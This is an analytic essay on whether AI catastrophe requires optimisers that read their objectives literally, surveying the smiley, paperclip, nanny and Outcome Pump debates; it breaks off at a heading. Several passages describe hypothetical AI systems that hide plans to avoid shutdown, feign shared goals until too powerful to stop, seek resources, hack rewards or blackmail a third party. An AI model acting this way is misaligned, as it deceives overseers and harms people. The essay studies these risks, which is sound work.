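# Whether Catastrophe from Powerful Optimisers Requires Objectives That Ignore What Was Meant

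## The argument that disaster needs a literal-minded optimiser

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or plans that score highest on some measure, called its objective. Programmers may write the objective by hand, the system may learn it from data, or someone may state it in ordinary words. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence describes optimisers that do exactly what their objective rewards and ruin what their makers wanted. Catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm of comparable scale. Critics answer that a machine clever enough to cause a catastrophe would also be clever enough to see what its makers wanted, so the stories describe a machine that could not exist. The dispute is more than twenty years old and continues in 2026.

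### The smiling-face machine

The argument began with a proposal for making machines safe, which has become the standard example of a literal-minded design. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested giving machines emotions instead of laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it.

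Hibbard wanted people to be happy and to prosper. That is the objective's intended meaning, which is what the people who give the objective are trying to bring about. The machine's actual objective is the output of a trained recogniser. This is a proxy, an objective people use in place of what they want because they cannot write that down exactly. The proxy and the intended meaning agree on the faces and voices in the training data.

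Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that they would diverge once the machine grew powerful. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in Hibbard (2003), he pointed out that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such an objective, and that the design would appear to work until the machine could build them. In a 2006 draft of the chapter published as Yudkowsky (2008), he replaced the mannequins with smileys, asking whether Hibbard's machine would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces.

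Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smileys would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that Yudkowsky's story assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky (2006) answered, in an email of 12 June, that he meant a failure of friendliness. He said a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a smile, because telling two things apart requires only information that is in the things themselves. Sorting them into "good example" and "bad example" requires something more. In his example, a machine trains on fifteen labelled items, with three human smiles marked positive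 and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked negative. It later meets eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three smileys, three galaxies and two nanofactories. A rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that also accepts the smileys both fit the training items perfectly.

There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen items into positive and negative, and the fifteen old labels alone exclude none of them. The way the learner generalises determines which sorting it picks, and Yudkowsky claimed that extra computing power does not push a learner towards the one its programmers had in mind.

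This answers the charge of contradiction, since a machine can tell two things apart and still count both as positive. But the labels leave open whether a real learner would count smileys as smiles, and Hibbard could still hold that a learner good enough to run a galaxy would generalise much as people do. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different fault, that a machine valuing people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the smiley argument moot. That machine can recognise satisfaction but produces it in a way Hibbard had not wanted.

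The other standard example comes from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine interprets "paperclip" correctly, and the harm comes from everything its objective leaves out.

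Both machines are literal optimisers, meaning their choices depend only on the objective as formally given, not on what anyone intended it to mean. A literal optimiser may use facts about people's intentions to predict what will happen, just as it uses facts about the weather, but those facts never change how it ranks the outcomes.

### Wiener's magic and Russell's variables

Folk tales about wishes granted too literally predate computers, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1964) applied them to automation in *God and Golem, Inc.* He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man then comes from the factory where the son works to say that the son has died in an accident, and brings £200 from the company as consolation. Magic, Wiener wrote, is "singularly literal-minded" and gives you what you asked for, whatever you intended. He expected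 automation to be the same, including machines that learn. A machine programmed to win a war game under some conventional definition of victory, he argued, will pursue that victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition explicitly includes survival.

Wiener thought the danger came partly from people losing the chance to correct a machine while it runs. People usually get what they want through feedback. They compare partial results with their hopes and turn back before it is too late. If engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the machine will carry out a badly framed wish in full before anyone can stop it. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car that had no handle for taking over.

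Fifty years later the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated the idea in terms of variables. He was replying to Jaron Lanier, who had argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that fear of autonomous algorithms distracts people from the physical devices through which anyone, human or machine, could do harm. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

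A toy case shows why an optimiser changes variables that its objective leaves out. Suppose 100 units of land can go to factories (f) or farms (g), so that f + g = 100, and the objective counts only f. The optimum is f = 100 and g = 0. Nothing in the objective penalises farms, but they take up land that factories could use. Russell's "often" is needed because an optimiser gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect its score. In the longer passage that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reproduced, he added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to secure its own existence and to acquire resources, since both help with its task. Few variables will be irrelevant to a system that gathers resources without limit. Later authors proved formal versions of his remark.

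Wiener was writing about the difference between what people ask for and what they intend. Russell's similar warning is about what an objective omits, and it doesn't depend on how well the system understands the people who wrote the objective.

### The argument in steps

Hibbard's complaint about the smileys generalises into an argument against the whole family of stories:

1. In the disasters described, the harm comes about because a system optimises a function regardless of what its terms mean.
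2. A system capable of causing such a disaster has to out-plan human beings, and for that it has to reason well about what they mean.
3. A system that reasons well about meaning does not optimise a function regardless of what its terms mean.
4. So the disasters described will not happen.

Critics tend to leave step 3 unstated. Hibbard inferred directly from the machine's intelligence that it would not mistake smileys for happiness, and Yudkowsky attacked that inference by distinguishing telling things apart from classifying them. Step 2 is much less contentious, and both men accepted something like it.

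Richard Loosemore developed the argument at length in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. More recently, Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, endorsed the point that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a mark of superintelligence. He added a reason that was not available in 2006. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in his view they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so they acquire intelligence and values together. He still treats badly specified objectives as a real problem, and cites learning systems that exploit loopholes in their reward.

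### Three ways of ignoring a meaning

Whether step 3 holds depends on what "regardless of what its terms mean" amounts to. The phrase covers three different conditions.

A system may have no representation of what its user meant. The purest example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting the world until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to try to get his mother out of a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he points it at a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has no representation of rescue, her life or his wishes. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note objecting to readers who took the essay to claim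 that superintelligences would fail to understand human values. He pointed out that the Pump is not an AI and said he had meant it to show how much information a system's goals would need to contain.

Alternatively, a system may represent the intended meaning without being motivated by it. Such a machine can predict that its programmers would be horrified by a galaxy of smileys, and could explain why, but the prediction has no influence on which outcomes it prefers. Yudkowsky defended this kind of machine in his email of 12 June. It resembles a tax adviser who knows what the legislature intended but cares only about what the statute permits.

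The remaining condition concerns the objective, which may be a fixed formula that takes no account of what was meant. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an email of 6 June that nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is weak, it cannot make smileys by the galaxy, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it is strong, its makers' frowns count for little against an enormous number of smileys. Hibbard had moved away from fixed formulas by then. In his 2004 design, the machine kept learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the gap between the objective and what was meant, since tiny loudspeakers chirping approval might count as agreement.

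These conditions can occur separately. A machine could understand its makers completely and still pursue a fixed formula, and a fixed formula would do no harm if it happened to capture everything people care about. Step 2 excludes only the system that does not represent what was meant, because a powerful planner must understand more than the Outcome Pump does. To exclude the other two, a critic has to show either that understanding shapes what a system pursues or that nobody would give a powerful system a fixed formula.

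### Enough for catastrophe, or needed for it

The debate also tends to confuse two claims. One is that literalness is enough for catastrophe, meaning that a sufficiently powerful literal optimiser with a faulty objective would cause one. The other is that catastrophe needs literalness, meaning that no powerful optimiser would cause one unless it was literal. Neither claim implies the other. Something can be enough to cause an outcome without being needed for it, as a dropped match is enough to burn down a house even though house fires have other causes.

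The smileys, the paperclips, the monkey's paw and Russell's variables bear on whether literal-mindedness is enough to cause catastrophe. Even for that, they depend on further assumptions, chiefly that the system is powerful and that nobody can correct it in time, as Wiener saw. They are not evidence that catastrophe requires literal-mindedness, because examples of disasters happening one way cannot show that they never happen another way. One convincing case of a powerful optimiser that took full account of what people meant and still caused a catastrophe would refute that claim.

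Yet the critics' argument is reassuring only if that claim is true. If all four steps are sound, they show that the disasters in the stories will not happen. To conclude that powerful optimisers will cause no catastrophe, the critics also need the literalness premise, which is that catastrophe from such a system requires a literal optimiser. The question here is whether that premise is true.

People have taken four positions on this argument. Hibbard and like-minded critics hold that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would not read its goals literally. Yudkowsky and others hold that a system can understand what its makers meant without caring about it. A third group holds that designers can build objectives that refer to what people meant, so that the system has to find out their meaning to know its own goal. A fourth holds that systems that faithfully follow what people meant can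 also cause catastrophe.

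## The case that dangerous intelligence would not read its goals literally

The critics' best argument, which does not assume that machines would be kind, starts from the fact that no instruction spells everything out. A robot told to clear the table has to work out from context that the plates go in the sink, not the bin, and that the half-full bottle of wine stays. It has to interpret each smaller task it sets itself in the same way. A machine able to out-plan humanity would have to be extremely good at this. To be a literal optimiser as well, it would have to use this skill on every goal in its plan except the top one. The critics think that such a machine could not exist, or would be too inept to hurt anyone.

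This is an argument for step 3 above, the step from understanding a meaning to acting on it.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip: Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore (2014) tried to prove step 3 by showing that a machine that takes its goals literally contradicts itself. The nanny comes from a 2012 New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer, told to maximise human pleasure, putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a variant by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

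He traced such stories to a type of design that he named Canonical Logical AI. A machine of this type stores its knowledge as propositions whose elements stand for things in the world. Its goals are propositions too, and a planner breaks them down into subgoals. A utility function gives each state of the world a number, which the machine tries to make as large as possible. His charge of incoherence then goes like this:

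1. The stories assume that the machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Once it has reached a conclusion, perhaps with a probability attached, it acts on the conclusion and lets nothing in the context count against it.
2. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and new information may overturn what it believes. Limited computing power also forces it to cut searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where the search happened to stop.
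3. The programmers tell the nanny that the drip plan is exactly this sort of failure. For the story to continue, the nanny has to answer that it doesn't care.
4. So the machine knows that it is fallible and behaves as if it were not, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate that.

Loosemore stressed that his argument does not rely on human morality. He held the machine to ordinary standards of consistency, so he rejected the complaint that he expected it to think like a person.

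He also predicted that such a machine, if built, would notice the flaw in its design and either "blow a logical fuse" or redesign itself. The redesigned machine would be what he called a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint is a preference that the system can override when enough others conflict with it. He considered human brains to be systems of this kind, so he counted about seven billion working examples, but no Canonical Logical AI had come near human level. He concluded that even the worst-designed logical machine would turn itself into a safe one.

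That conclusion doesn't follow from the argument about consistency. A machine that discovers its reasoning is unreliable has a motive to reason better, but reasoning better with the same objective would make it a more competent nanny. Consistency gives it no motive to replace its objective with the one its makers had in mind.

Loosemore had a stronger point about what he called checking code, a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. They were describing different designs. A machine that maximises approval has a reason to produce it by rewiring people, but one that may not act without approval would first need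 permission to rewire them.

### Infallible beliefs and unquestioned goals

Some readers thought Loosemore had misdescribed the machine. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum exchange about the paper, one commenter proposed "value infallibility or goal infallibility" as a better name. The nanny can be thoroughly humble about its beliefs. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a state extracted from training data as closely as possible. It may accept correction about how brains work or which drug to use, but nobody can persuade it that it has misread its goal, because remarks about true happiness or human rights have no bearing on whether the chemistry matches that state.

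If that is right, there is no contradiction. A machine can hold that its reasoning may be wrong and still aim at a certain brain state, because the aim is not a conclusion of that reasoning. This is a version of the general reply that knowing what people want is different from caring about it.

When another commenter thought that Loosemore was really complaining about rigid goals, he replied with the example of a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner, which turns its goals into plans, concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener predicts that this will leave smears of charcoal, and it hears the people in the kitchen protesting. It also knows from its own design that bad programming produced the plan and that it will carry out the plan anyway. Loosemore argued that such a machine implicitly believes its planner is always right,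 since it acts as though it believed this. He used "doctrine" only as a label for a machine in that position.

The strawberry example is a poor analogy for the nanny, though, because burning the fruit defeats the gardener's own goal of getting strawberries picked. The nanny's drip horrifies its programmers, but it does produce the brain state that its objective rewards, so the plan works by the only standard the machine applies. Loosemore's other examples in the thread are like the gardener. One machine tries to reply to a move in a game of postal chess but takes the baby out to the compost heap, and another tries to cook eggs but ends up at the table saw. He was surely right that a machine this incompetent could not impose its will on anything, but the disaster stories are about a machine that achieves its goal.

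His claim that a literal machine would fail long before it became powerful has the same weakness. He granted that certain planning mechanisms would behave as the stories describe, but argued that a machine that did "that kind of thing" throughout its development would never learn enough about the world to outsmart people. This argument is convincing for the gardener. But a machine whose plans served its objective well would keep succeeding as it developed, and while it was weak, most ways to score highly would also please its makers, as with the smiley machine.

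The exchange came close to the real disagreement, which is about architecture. Each side treated its own picture of the machine as the default. As one commenter observed, Loosemore's opponents picture a machine with its goals in a separate compartment and ask what extra component would bring in knowledge about human happiness, while Loosemore pictures a machine with no compartments and asks what extra component would keep that knowledge out.

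The commenters also argued about the difference between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. One pointed out that a machine would drop an instrumental goal that had stopped serving its final goal, but would have no such reason to drop the final goal itself. Loosemore called the distinction artificial. He suggested giving no goal special status and relying on a mass of contextual constraints to keep the machine on course. He complained that the stories assume engineers who have done their best, so his opponents could not fairly refuse an obvious fix. By then he was recommending a safer design, which does not show that the dangerous design is impossible.

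The recommended design is vulnerable to constraints that fail together. Loosemore thought that a terrible plan could get past the constraints only if most of them, probably thousands, failed simultaneously and independently. If 1,000 constraints are each wrong one time in ten, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least half are wrong together is less than one in 10^200. But constraints learned from the same data can be wrong for the same reason, and then the chance that they all fail is roughly the chance of that shared cause. An opponent in the thread also objected that there is a right answer for the constraints to settle on when a system interprets a picture, but people disagree about what would be good for humanity, so it is much less clear what the constraints should settle on there.

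### Interpretation as a part of intelligence

Steven Pinker put the critics' view more briefly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He counted weighing conflicting goals and working out from context what a speaker intends as parts of intelligence. In his view, a machine that turned people into paperclips because someone had asked for paperclips would lack both abilities, so it would not be very intelligent.

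The claim that intelligence includes understanding what people mean is plausible, and step 2 of the critics' argument already depends on it. It supports step 3 less, since con artists are also expert at interpreting other people's intentions but use that skill for their own purposes. Pinker's point also fits best where the goal is given as an instruction in words, whereas Hibbard's machine had a trained recogniser and no speaker to interpret.

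Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, doubted in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that anyone can separate goals from the rest of a mind. She described human intelligence as a closely integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and argued that research on cognition does not support the idea of a pure rationality that could exist apart from these. Her argument goes further than Pinker's because it concerns what a mind wants as well as what it understands. However, her evidence comes mostly from humans, and programs that play chess far better than people have little or no emotion or common sense. Mitchell could answer that chess is a narrow skill and that nobody has separated rationality from these traits in a general intelligence.

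### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) build on this suspicion to claim that the standard argument that AI threatens human survival is logically faulty. They reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

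They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who argue for the first mean general intelligence, an intellect like ours that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain. People who argue for the second mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a fixed end that someone else has set. An argument is invalid if its central word changes meaning between premises, even if the premises are true.

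The argument would work if a single sense could make both premises true, so Müller and Cannon tried each sense in turn.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis starts to look doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, including for ethical reasons. Even someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to question that goal. A much greater intellect should be able to do the same, and anyone who thinks otherwise needs to explain why.

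Müller and Cannon question the other premise if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already outperform every human player but threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider that world and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving from a narrow frame to a wider one, and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child does the same when she decides that the point is for both of them to have a nice time, and lets the child win.

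Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, the program can think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find no principled place to draw this line. If the program can work out everything that is relevant to winning, they ask, why would it not see that reflecting on the goal is relevant too? Loosemore had a similar worry, but this version doesn't depend on the machine contradicting itself.

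They anticipate the reply that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and have no motivation to change it. They allow that this is possible but say it would need substantial argument. They also admit that they may have made a mistake somewhere. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they do not count such a system as a general superintelligence.

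### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. A good instrumental reasoner steps outside the game to consider the off switch when the switch affects its chances.

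He found an ambiguity in the question of which thoughts are open to the Go program. A thought is open in a weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true. Every thought that people can have is open to a superintelligence in that sense, including the thought that killing everyone would be bad. A thought is open in a stronger sense if the machine can also conclude that it is true. More intelligence can make a thought less open in this sense, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". The claim that killing everyone would be bad even if the number of wins stayed the same is then false, and the machine would be right to reject it.

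Häggström also explained why reflection might leave a final goal unchanged. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and at that moment its criterion is still the number of paperclips. In most situations, keeping its current goal would lead to more of them, so it does not change. The exceptions are strange, such as his example of a more powerful machine that threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the new goal. The maximiser agrees at once because doing so will result in more paperclips.

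Müller and Cannon said the standard argument is invalid because no single notion of intelligence works for both premises. Häggström answers by describing one that does. Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals in every domain, including ethical reasoning, but it does not guarantee that such reasoning will change what the system pursues.

Häggström's reply is weaker on whether the orthogonality thesis is true of such a system. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. He concedes that this involves "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

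Commenters on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* had already debated the same argument. One said that if a system can change what it values, then its real, fixed value is the process by which it makes those changes. Another replied that this definition is too broad. A paperclip machine that crashes is following its code, but nobody would say that crashing was its goal all along. The objection is a good one, because if everything a system ends up doing counts as its goal, then no system could ever revise its goal, and the claim that goals are stable becomes empty.

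Häggström says his argument would fail only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but does not give it a probability of zero, so he treats it as lowering the risk without removing it.

Müller and Cannon's argument may not need morality to be objective, since people revise their goals without first settling whether it is. Häggström thinks people can do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. He may be right, but a machine that acquired its goals by learning could be just as confused. His argument about paperclips applies to a machine that already has one definite final goal and knows what it is. Neither paper tries to answer the empirical question of whether training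 would produce such a machine. Häggström's reply therefore defeats the claim that the standard argument is invalid, but it doesn't remove the doubt about whether a general intelligence would keep a goal like making paperclips.

The literalness premise would remain unproved even if Müller and Cannon were right about everything. They expect a general intelligence to test its goals against ethics, which is different from testing them against what its makers meant. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept those arguments, though it might bring about extinction without harming anyone. A machine that acted on them would end the human species without taking any instruction literally.

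### Values as filters of relevance

Heylighen links intelligence to values for a different reason. A thinker without values, he argues, would face too many possibilities. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. Natural selection has given animals many of them, each dealing with part of the problem of staying alive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before its poison can do harm. Values like this also filter what is relevant, so an animal notices dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

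Heylighen thinks that without such filters, any intelligence runs into the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research about how a system can tell which of the countless facts and consequences in a situation are worth considering. He gives the example of chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. For a language model, he imagines a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. That gives 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers, too many for any physical computer to score them all and pick the best.

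He argues that language models avoid this problem because they never try to solve it. A model builds its answer a few words at a time, continuing the text so far in a plausible way. The people who wrote its training texts mostly respect ordinary moral norms, so the plausible continuations mostly respect them too. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

Heylighen applies this to the paperclip story. Someone asks a language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, and the model draws on what it knows about machinery and materials. Even if it were clever enough to discover a process that could turn living tissue into paperclips, it would not propose feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step (he puts the probability at zero). Every intermediate step has to be plausible in the same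 way, so the final goal alone never determines the means.

This is a better argument for step 3 than Hibbard or Loosemore had, because it describes a mechanism by which a system might acquire its understanding and preferences together, and real systems use it. A language model is much closer to Loosemore's machine without compartments than to his Canonical Logical AI.

These enormous numbers support Heylighen's case less than he wants, however, because a planner does not need to list every option. Chess programs cannot examine 4 × 10^88 sequences either, yet they beat every human player while pursuing a single fixed objective. They follow the promising lines and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Heylighen himself describes such shortcuts, including hill-climbing, in which a system repeatedly moves to whichever nearby option looks best. He objects that most shortcuts work only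 for one type of problem, and that judging the next step in the open world takes a value system sensitive to context. He may well be right, but those values need only track progress towards the system's own objective. A chess program rates some positions higher than others because they tend to lead to wins, and it does not need its programmers' moral values to do this. The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant, but it does not settle whose purposes that sense serves.

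Heylighen's case against power-seeking machines has a similar gap. He argues that no agent could ever finish removing every obstacle to its goal. A paperclip maximiser trying to do so would have to list them all, from termites and nesting birds to sunspots, and then work out how its billions of countermeasures affect one another. But a machine could do enormous harm by dealing with only a few of the obstacles that matter most, just as armies win wars without a plan for every contingency.

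Heylighen also grants that a developer could force a strict utility function on a language model, so that only the score counted. He thinks this would be a bad idea, partly because it would make the model less flexible and creative, and partly because it would invite reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The stronger the pressure to maximise one measure, he writes, the more likely the system is to look for such routes. The protection he describes therefore depends on the model's steps being selected for human plausibility, and it weakens when they are selected by a score.

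Suppose a language model proposes a harmful shortcut in one plan out of every 1,000. A user who takes the first plan will almost never see one. But suppose a program asks the model for 1,000 plans and keeps whichever scores highest. The chance that at least one plan contains the shortcut is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 plans it is over 99 per cent. If a plan with the shortcut scores highest, the program will choose it. This arrangement also avoids the frame problem, because the model narrows the search to plausible plans and the program only has to compare their scores. Heylighen's argument would hold here only if the probability of a harmful plan were zero, or so low that no realistic amount of searching would find one.

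He still thinks it astronomically unlikely that such a maximiser would ever be in a position to exterminate humanity. His reason is that it could not examine every option, but chess programs play well without doing so.

Another of Heylighen's examples shows that a model's learned values can fail without any strict maximisation. To help a user who is about to lose their job, a language model looks for incriminating evidence with which to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen proposes guardrails, meaning extra training to refuse obvious wrongs. The model would not need them if blackmail were as implausible a continuation as feeding people to a paperclip factory. The model also correctly interprets the user's wish to keep the job, but harms someone else in pursuing it.

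## The case that understanding a goal does not make a system care about it

People who defend the disaster stories usually accept step 2 of the critics' argument, that a machine able to out-plan humanity would know what its makers wanted, perhaps better than the makers did. They reject step 3 because they think knowing what someone wants does not by itself give a system any reason to provide it.

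The standard model of rational choice shows how this could be so. An agent assigns each possible outcome s a utility, U(s), which measures how much it wants that outcome. It also estimates P(s | a), the probability of that outcome if it takes action a. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, adding up over all the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Everything the agent learns about the world, including what its makers want, goes into P. U stays the same unless the agent's design lets it change.

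Suppose a machine's only objective is to produce smiles. It can drug people, which would produce 1,000 smiles, or tell them jokes, which would produce 100. At first it assumes that nobody would object to the drug, so it prefers that plan. Then it learns that its makers would be appalled, and that there is a 95 per cent chance they would switch it off before it produced any smiles. The drug plan is now expected to produce only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 smiles, so the machine tells jokes, and its makers may well conclude that it cares about their wishes. But if it can cut the chance of interruption to 50 per cent by hiding the drug plan, that plan is expected to produce 500 smiles, and the machine drugs people. Its knowledge of what people wanted affected its choices only by changing its estimate of how likely they were to stop it.

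This model of choice assumes that an agent's wants and beliefs are separate, which Loosemore denied. It therefore shows that a system could understand people without caring what they want, but not that every intelligent system is built this way.

### Wishes, seeds and final goals

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is mainly about how much a goal would have to contain before anyone could safely give it to a powerful device. In his example, a man asks a device called the Outcome Pump to get his mother out of a building, and it does so by blowing the building up. Yudkowsky then supposes that the man tries again, this time ruling out futures in which the building's materials end up scattered over a wide area. Each such patch rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, so the Pump finds a future in which his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

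The Pump even has an Emergency Regret Button, and it makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam falls on the man as he reaches for it. A future in which he is dead satisfies the condition as well as one in which he is content, so the button does not reliably build his judgement into the device.

The man never finishes patching his wish because his objection to the explosion comes from what he values, not from a stored rule against exploding buildings. He foresees that the explosion would kill his mother, and he wants her to live. He also doesn't want her to be burned or terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. A brain is finite, so these preferences must have a finite description, but it could be very long. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an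 entire human morality." A genie that shared all the wisher's standards would be safe, but the wisher would hardly need to tell it what to do.

That conclusion is about the content of goals. The Pump understands nothing, so it cannot be an example of a system that understands and doesn't care. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), partly in answer to Loosemore, that a system can understand a goal without caring about it.

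Bensinger argues that being superintelligent ensures that a machine's picture of the world includes a person's values, but not that its utility function refers to them. He opens with a parody of the critics, in which a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody built it to hate him, so the disaster is impossible. He has overlooked the explanation that the machine didn't care what he meant.

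Bensinger argues that we can't simply program a machine to do what we mean, even if it will eventually know what that is, because we have to give it goals before it can understand us. Programmers would write what he calls a seed AI, a weaker program that then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed cannot yet understand an instruction such as "do what we mean", and the programmers don't know how to express it in code, so they have to write down criteria that seem to them good signs of the right goal. By the time the system is clever enough to see where those criteria go wrong, it is using the same criteria to decide whether to correct them. It could rewrite itself to be benevolent, but it would do so only if it had started with some goal that favoured the change.

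He also doubted that a general ability to follow meaning would be easier to program than good values, because working out what "be friendly" means may require knowing everything one would need to know about human values and also solving a translation problem. He argued that a system can detect and correct false beliefs about the world because they tend to make it fail at what it attempts, but that it gets no such signal from a wrong goal, since its plans can keep succeeding by its own standard.

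Bensinger thought that whoever found out how to build a machine that cares about its makers' intentions would have solved the problem, and that the machine's future intelligence would not solve it for them. He did not say that building such a machine was impossible.

His argument about timing was convincing for the machines he had in mind. It applies less well to language models, which can follow the intended meaning of an instruction long before anyone would call them superintelligent. Matthew Barnett has made this point against the whole line of thought.

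Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known statement of this argument. It describes "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves its final goal in a way that its programmers would hate. For example, a system told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligent system may know that nobody meant this. But "its final goal is to make us happy", he writes, and doing what the programmers meant when they wrote the code is a different goal. The system would care about their intentions only as a means to its own end. It might find out what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same until it was too powerful to stop.

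One could object to Bostrom's example that a machine whose goal really is to make people happy, and which understands happiness as well as we do, would have no reason to choose the electrodes. The example works only if the machine has two concepts of happiness, a rich one that it uses to predict people and a crude one in its goal. Bostrom had a reason to expect this, because programming languages have no term for happiness and he thought programmers would have to define it using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. They would have to write that definition before the machine had learned a better one, and nothing would replace it in the goal once the machine had.

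A system can go wrong even without misreading its goal. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group summary of this part of the book, includes a machine whose only goal is to make exactly ten paperclips. After making them, it can always become more confident that there are ten, so it keeps consuming resources to check. The machine understands "ten" and "paperclips" perfectly well, but it does not share its makers' unstated wish that it should stop.

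### What the orthogonality thesis establishes

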